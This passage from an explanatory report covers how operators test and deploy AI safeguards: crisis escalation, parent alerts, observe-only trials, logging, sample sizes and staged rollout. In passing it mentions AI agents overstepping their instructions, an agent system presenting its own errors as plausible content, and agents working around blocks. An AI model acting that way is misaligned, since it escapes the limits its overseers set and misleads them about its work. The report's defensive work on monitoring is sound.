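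Geist thinks OpenAI should be judged on its process and on whether the company followed that process. This is fairer than judging the decision only by the deaths that followed, but it doesn't necessarily clear the company. If leaders overruled two trained reviewers who saw a credible threat, as the lawsuits allege, the process may have been at fault.

A lower threshold could also make people stop confiding. In the example, the loose standard's gain would disappear if it led one in nine future attackers to hide their plans. The closest evidence comes from therapy. Griffin Edwards compared American states in a 2014 study and found that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have avoided treatment or said less, and therapists may have turned away potentially violent patients. This evidence is only suggestive because states differ in many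 ways and many chatbot users may not know the reporting rules.

The harm of a needless referral also depends on who receives it. A local crisis team that includes a nurse may frighten people less than armed police, so an operator could justify contacting it on weaker evidence. But an operator with users in nearly every country may not know which town a user lives in, or whether it has such a team. O'Leary promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, which should at least avoid delays in finding the right office.

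### Asking about suicide

When a user is thinking about suicide, the model is already talking to the person in danger. That person can answer questions and accept help, but may stop talking if they expect the police to come.

OpenAI was slow to look for signs of self-harm. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, influence operations and child exploitation, but not self-harm. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, from August 2025, describes training ChatGPT to direct suicidal users to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in the UK. At that time, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Its April 2026 procedure also mentions the police only in cases of harm to others.

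Asking about suicide does not seem to put the idea into someone's head, though people often worry that it will. In a trial published in 2005, Madelyn Gould and colleagues gave 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State a survey with or without questions about suicide. Afterwards, 4.7% of the students who had received the questions reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Among students with symptoms of depression, those who had received the questions seemed less distressed than those who had not. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2014, and none found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts after such questions.

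A model that notices warning signs can ask directly whether the person is thinking about killing themselves. Asking takes a few seconds, and the answer is much better evidence than a filter's score. Someone who was exaggerating about a bad day can explain, and someone in danger may say so for the first time. If the model refuses or abruptly ends the chat, it loses that evidence, and the person may feel rejected.

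In these studies, researchers asked students a few questions in a setting where those at risk could get help from a person, so the results don't show that hours of conversation with a chatbot are safe. Someone in despair at three in the morning may have only a chatbot to talk to, and one that agrees too readily can deepen that despair. The evidence supports asking these questions and continuing the conversation while helping the person reach somebody else.

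Talking also has limits. If a user writes that they have already hurt themselves and are losing consciousness, a list of phone numbers may be useless, and the operator may be the only one who knows. Serious harm is then likely, and within an hour it may be too late to help. A rule against ever contacting emergency services in self-harm cases gives privacy too much weight here. The rule makes more sense in the much more common case of a user who has suicidal thoughts but no immediate plan.

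### Telling a parent or a friend

An operator can alert someone who knows the user, a step between referring the user to a crisis line and contacting the police. Since autumn 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. If the system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents by email, text message or push notification. Parents can't read the conversations, and the alert includes only what they need to support the teenager's safety. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted linked parents if it closes a teenager's account over violence.

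Outside tests suggest that parents shouldn't rely on these alerts. In October 2026, Common Sense Media, a child safety group, called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). In November, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a nonprofit, tested ChatGPT with simulated child users. Parents received no notification in almost all cases where a child seemed to be in crisis, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The group also judged 41% of the responses harmful, including a goodbye letter written for a simulated 13-year-old.

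The nonprofit campaigns on this issue and is helping Oregon with a lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of misleading parents, so its results need independent confirmation. The failure rate for alerts is still alarming. An alert can fail because the filter misses the distress, a reviewer dismisses it or takes too long, or the message doesn't reach the parent. These causes have different remedies, and OpenAI could find out which is responsible by testing the whole process with its own accounts. An unreliable alert system can be worse than none, because parents may take the absence of an alert as a sign that their child is fine.

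Even a reliable alert can do harm if the parent who receives it is the cause of the distress. A teenager whose father hits them, or who fears being thrown out for being gay, may be in more danger after the alert. Reviewers should look for signs of this before they notify anyone, and a teenager could name another adult in advance, perhaps an aunt or a school counsellor.

OpenAI announced a similar option for adults in April 2026, which lets users choose a trusted contact to be notified when the user may need support. Because users agree to this while they are well, an alert surprises them less than a call to the police would. A mistaken alert also does less harm, so the operator can send one on weaker evidence. But the people with nobody to name may be the ones who most need help, and a friend who is asleep won't see the message until morning. The operator therefore needs to know whether the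 contact has seen the alert, and needs a plan in case nobody responds.

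## Running a safeguard in observe-only mode before it may act

Before an operator lets a safeguard alert a parent or close an account, it can find out how often the alarms would be wrong. In observe-only mode, the safeguard runs on real traffic and records what it would have done, but does nothing. Engineers call this shadow mode, and medical researchers call it a silent trial. The operator takes four steps:

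1. Write down the results that the safeguard has to achieve before it may act.
2. Run it on live traffic and record each decision it would have made.
3. Mix the alarms with a random sample of other cases, and have people label them without knowing which are which.
4. If the results are good enough, let the safeguard act, at first only in some cases or with a mild response.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% refusal rate of their final filter in this mode, so the measurement itself blocked nobody.

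### Email: none, quarantine, reject

Anyone can put a false sender address on an email. Under a standard called DMARC, the receiving mail service checks whether the owner of the domain (the part after the @) authorised the message. The owner publishes a policy for how receivers should handle messages that fail the check.

| Policy | What the owner asks the receiving service to do |
|---|---|
| None | Handle the message as usual |
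| Quarantine | Treat it as suspicious, for example by putting it in the spam folder |
| Reject | Refuse it |

Owners usually start with "none" and ask for reports, which show them legitimate mail that fails the check. This mail may come from a forgotten server or an outside company that sends mail for them. The IETF, which sets internet standards, requires owners to fix these failures before they choose a stronger policy, and warns that this may take many months. In its 2026 version of the standard, owners can also use a test setting to ask receivers to apply a policy one level milder than the published one, so "reject" works like "quarantine".

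In 2015 criminals sent about half a billion emails that pretended to come from HMRC, the UK tax authority. HMRC's *Combating phishing* (2016) says that it introduced controls gradually across its domains, and credits DMARC with 300 million fewer phishing emails that year. According to ITPro's *How HMRC fends off phishing attacks* (2017), the switch to "reject" had the most marked effect. Observation could at most have prepared for that switch, since a DMARC policy of "none" stops no mail.

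Yahoo's switch to "reject" in April 2014 disrupted mailing lists, which alter the messages they pass on and so often make them fail the check. John Levine, who ran several lists, explains in *Yahoo addresses a security problem by breaking every mailing list* (2014) that Gmail, Hotmail and others began refusing list messages written by Yahoo users. List software treats repeated refusals as a sign that the recipient's address is dead, so it was likely to unsubscribe people who had never used Yahoo. *DMARC from the perspective of the listadmin* (2014) reports that about a third of the addresses on some small community lists started bouncing mail from Yahoo users.

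Yahoo could have learned from reports that list mail was failing, but the reports couldn't have shown anyone losing a subscription, because nothing bounced until the policy took effect. Some experts had also wrongly argued that mail services would recognise well-run lists and make exceptions. The IETF now advises against "reject" for domains whose users post to mailing lists. It advises owners who still want "reject" to spend at least a month on "none" and as long on "quarantine" first.

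Operators can also observe for too long. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) found that about half of the domains with a DMARC record still had the policy "none". Some owners may have been preparing to adopt a stricter one, but interviews in *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) suggest that many kept a relaxed policy because they feared losing legitimate mail. Setting an end date in advance makes it harder to put off deciding whether to enforce.

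### A silent trial in a children's hospital

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict whether a child's swollen kidney has a blockage that will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from training. The researchers ran it on new patients in Toronto from August to December 2020. The doctors couldn't see its predictions and treated the children as usual.

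The AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. The model flagged all 523 kidney images in the trial, 387 of which showed no blockage. The team first suspected differences in the patients' ages and in which kidney had the blockage, but adjusting for those hardly helped. The main cause was that the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new ones as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85. A retrained version reached 0.91 to 0.92 in a second silent trial, which was a fairer test because the team had used the first trial's data to find the fix.

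The broken model had a perfect catch rate because it flagged everything. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports the opposite fault in two filters for AI models. They flagged none of 200 harmless inputs and none of 100 harmful ones, because the content never reached them. An operator needs both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate to detect both faults.

The repaired kidney model still flagged almost half of the unblocked kidneys in the second trial. Blockages were uncommon, so about four in five of its flags would have been wrong. Doctors might accept that many false alarms from a tool that only suggests a closer look, but not from one that schedules surgery.

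Many silent trials are less thorough. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of them but no formal guidelines for running one. Nearly all reported accuracy scores, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was wrong with the patients. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that the CANAIRI project is writing guidance and calling for mandatory silent trials.

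### What to record

For each case, the operator of an AI safeguard should log:

- the safeguard's version, threshold and score
- the response it would have chosen, and when
- when the harm or the irreversible step happened, if it did
- how the conversation or task ended
- the reviewer's label, and how long the review took

These entries give the false positive rate, the detection delay and the reviewers' workload. If a safeguard raises 400 alarms a day and each takes three minutes to review, the reviews take 20 hours a day, which is work for about three full-time people.

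Detection delay is easier to measure in observe-only mode because the conversation continues after the alarm, so reviewers can see when the harm occurred. Once the safeguard starts blocking, they can't be sure what would have happened otherwise.

Misses are much harder to count. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read at least 10,000 unflagged requests, on average, to find one miss. The operator therefore also needs a set of known dangerous cases to test the safeguard on. Because the log contains users' private messages, the operator should delete them once reviewers have finished.

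### How many cases are enough

A safeguard that raises no false alarms in 300 harmless cases could still have a false positive rate of about 1%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

If a test of *n* cases produces no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To show that a safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.05%, an operator therefore needs about 6,000 harmless cases with no false positives, or about 9,500 with one. Ordinary traffic provides this many cases quickly.

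Dangerous cases are scarcer, and an operator may have only 50. The table shows how much uncertainty that leaves.

| Test result | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|
| No false alarms in 300 harmless cases | False positives: 0–1% |
| No false alarms in 6,000 harmless cases | False positives: 0–0.05% |
| 45 of 50 dangerous cases caught | Caught: 79–96% |
| 50 of 50 dangerous cases caught | Caught: 94–100% |
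| 180 of 200 dangerous cases caught | Caught: 85–93% |

A safeguard that catches 45 of 50 dangerous cases could have a true miss rate anywhere from 4% to 21%. Anthropic's 52 cases of agents overstepping their instructions left a similarly wide range. Halving the range takes about four times as many cases.

These ranges also assume that the cases are independent. The 523 kidney images came from only 150 patients, and an operator would learn much less from 50 dangerous requests by three users than from 50 by different people.

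Even a small sample of alarms can be useful if people read them closely. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) checked 67 answers that a filter had classified as refusals and found that 63 were refusals (94%, with a range of 85–98%). In all four mistakes, the filter had matched a phrase in the middle of a real answer. A reviewer who finds such a pattern can often fix the problem without collecting more data.

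### What changes once the safeguard acts

An observe-only trial can't show how people or agents will respond to a safeguard, because they never encounter it. Users don't rephrase requests, complain, leave or tire of prompts. An agent has no block to work around, and a misuser has no reason to change tactics. HMRC, for example, expected criminals to switch to less convincing addresses once DMARC stopped them from forging its own.

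In medicine, *TRIAGE* recommends silent trials for detecting changes in the data or in a model's calibration. But researchers have to let doctors see the model's output to find out whether it causes alert fatigue or makes doctors rely on it too much.

A small randomised pilot should therefore follow the observation period. The operator turns the safeguard on for a randomly chosen share of users and compares them with the rest. The operator should randomise by user rather than by request, because otherwise a blocked user could try again and get through. Useful measures include completed tasks, repeated attempts, complaints and the number of people who stop using the service.

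The pilot's size depends on the smallest effect the operator needs to detect. If users normally complete 90% of their tasks, the pilot needs about 200 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 80%. Detecting a drop to 88% takes about 3,800 per group, so a pilot as small as the 50 tasks suggested for the agent critic can reveal only large effects. Even a large pilot would include few misusers, and they may need months to adapt to the safeguard, so the operator has to keep measuring after the full launch.

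### Giving it power in stages

An operator can start by letting the safeguard act only on the cases where it is most confident. *SIRF* (2026) describes a model that reviews cases flagged by an older risk-control system on an online platform. It escalates the clearest violations automatically, about 10% of all flagged cases, and releases the most clearly harmless ones. The rest stay with the old process. The paper doesn't report absolute numbers or exact thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how well this works, but the design limits the damage from uncertain decisions.

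Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes the move from observing to acting. Wu built a monitor to catch an AI agent system presenting its own errors as plausible content. On its first run, the monitor mistook a repeated star rating for filler text, a false alarm that would have recurred every day. After Wu fixed the problem, the monitor raised no alarms for 26 days.

Before looking at those results, Wu had set three conditions for letting the monitor affect quality scores and alert a person: no recurring false alarms, either a confirmed catch or a clean period, and an affordable cost. The monitor met all three. It again raised no alarms over the next 12 days of live data, so Wu reported its precision as "undefined" instead of claiming 100%.

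Fixing the conditions in advance was sensible, but the second was too lenient, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would pass it. In offline tests, this monitor had caught all six known kinds of failure but none of four new ones. Planting a few known failures in the live system would have been a better test. Just before the launch, Wu also found that the switch that would let the monitor act wasn't connected. Operators should test the switch in both directions, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises testing rollback before full deployment.

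After the launch, four signs suggest that the safeguard acts at the wrong moment or with the wrong response.

| Warning sign | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms come after the harm | The check is too late or waits for too much evidence | Check before the irreversible step, or hold it |
| A rising share of overrides | More false alarms, or tired users | Label a sample of the overrides |
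| Users switch the safeguard off | It interrupts too often | Remove prompts for actions that are easy to undo |
| Appeals mostly succeed | It acts on too little evidence | Add a second check, or start with a milder response |

The override rate is ambiguous by itself. If most of the overridden alarms were wrong, the safeguard needs better evidence; if most were right, people have stopped reading them. Appeal results are also hard to interpret because only some users appeal. Ten successful appeals out of 12 are alarming if the operator closed 50 accounts, but are weak evidence about the other decisions if it closed 50,000. The operator should also review a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed.

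### When watching is indefensible

In observe-only mode, the operator lets through harm that the safeguard would have stopped. For spam, a few weeks of this may be acceptable. But if a filter would stop one catastrophic misuse a month, worth a million units of harm, and wrongly block 10,000 requests a month, at 1 unit each, then a month of observation would avoid 10,000 units of harm from wrongful blocks and allow a million from the misuse. When the possible harm is severe and irreversible, the safeguard should act from the first day.

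Existing safeguards should stay on during any trial, as usual care did in Toronto. Reviewers also need permission to intervene, even though the trial is observe-only, if they are labelling a log and find a user describing an overdose in progress.

The operator has other ways to measure errors without exposing anyone to new harm. It can replay stored conversations through the safeguard, which shows what it would have flagged but not how people would have reacted. Stored conversations also reflect earlier users and models. The operator can also use simulated cases, including dangerous requests that have never occurred on the service, although these are often easier to recognise than real ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* puts simulation and replay before shadow mode, so even an operator that can accept the risk of observing without acting should start with them.

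A third option is to start with a strict rule and loosen it later, as Anthropic did with its biology filter for Fable 5. The looser rule can run in observe-only mode while the strict one is in force. Experts label each request that the strict rule blocks but the looser one would allow. If nearly all of these requests are harmless, the operator can adopt the looser rule for the topics where it has enough evidence. In the meantime, the strict rule blocks more harmless requests, so the operator should get the labeling done quickly.
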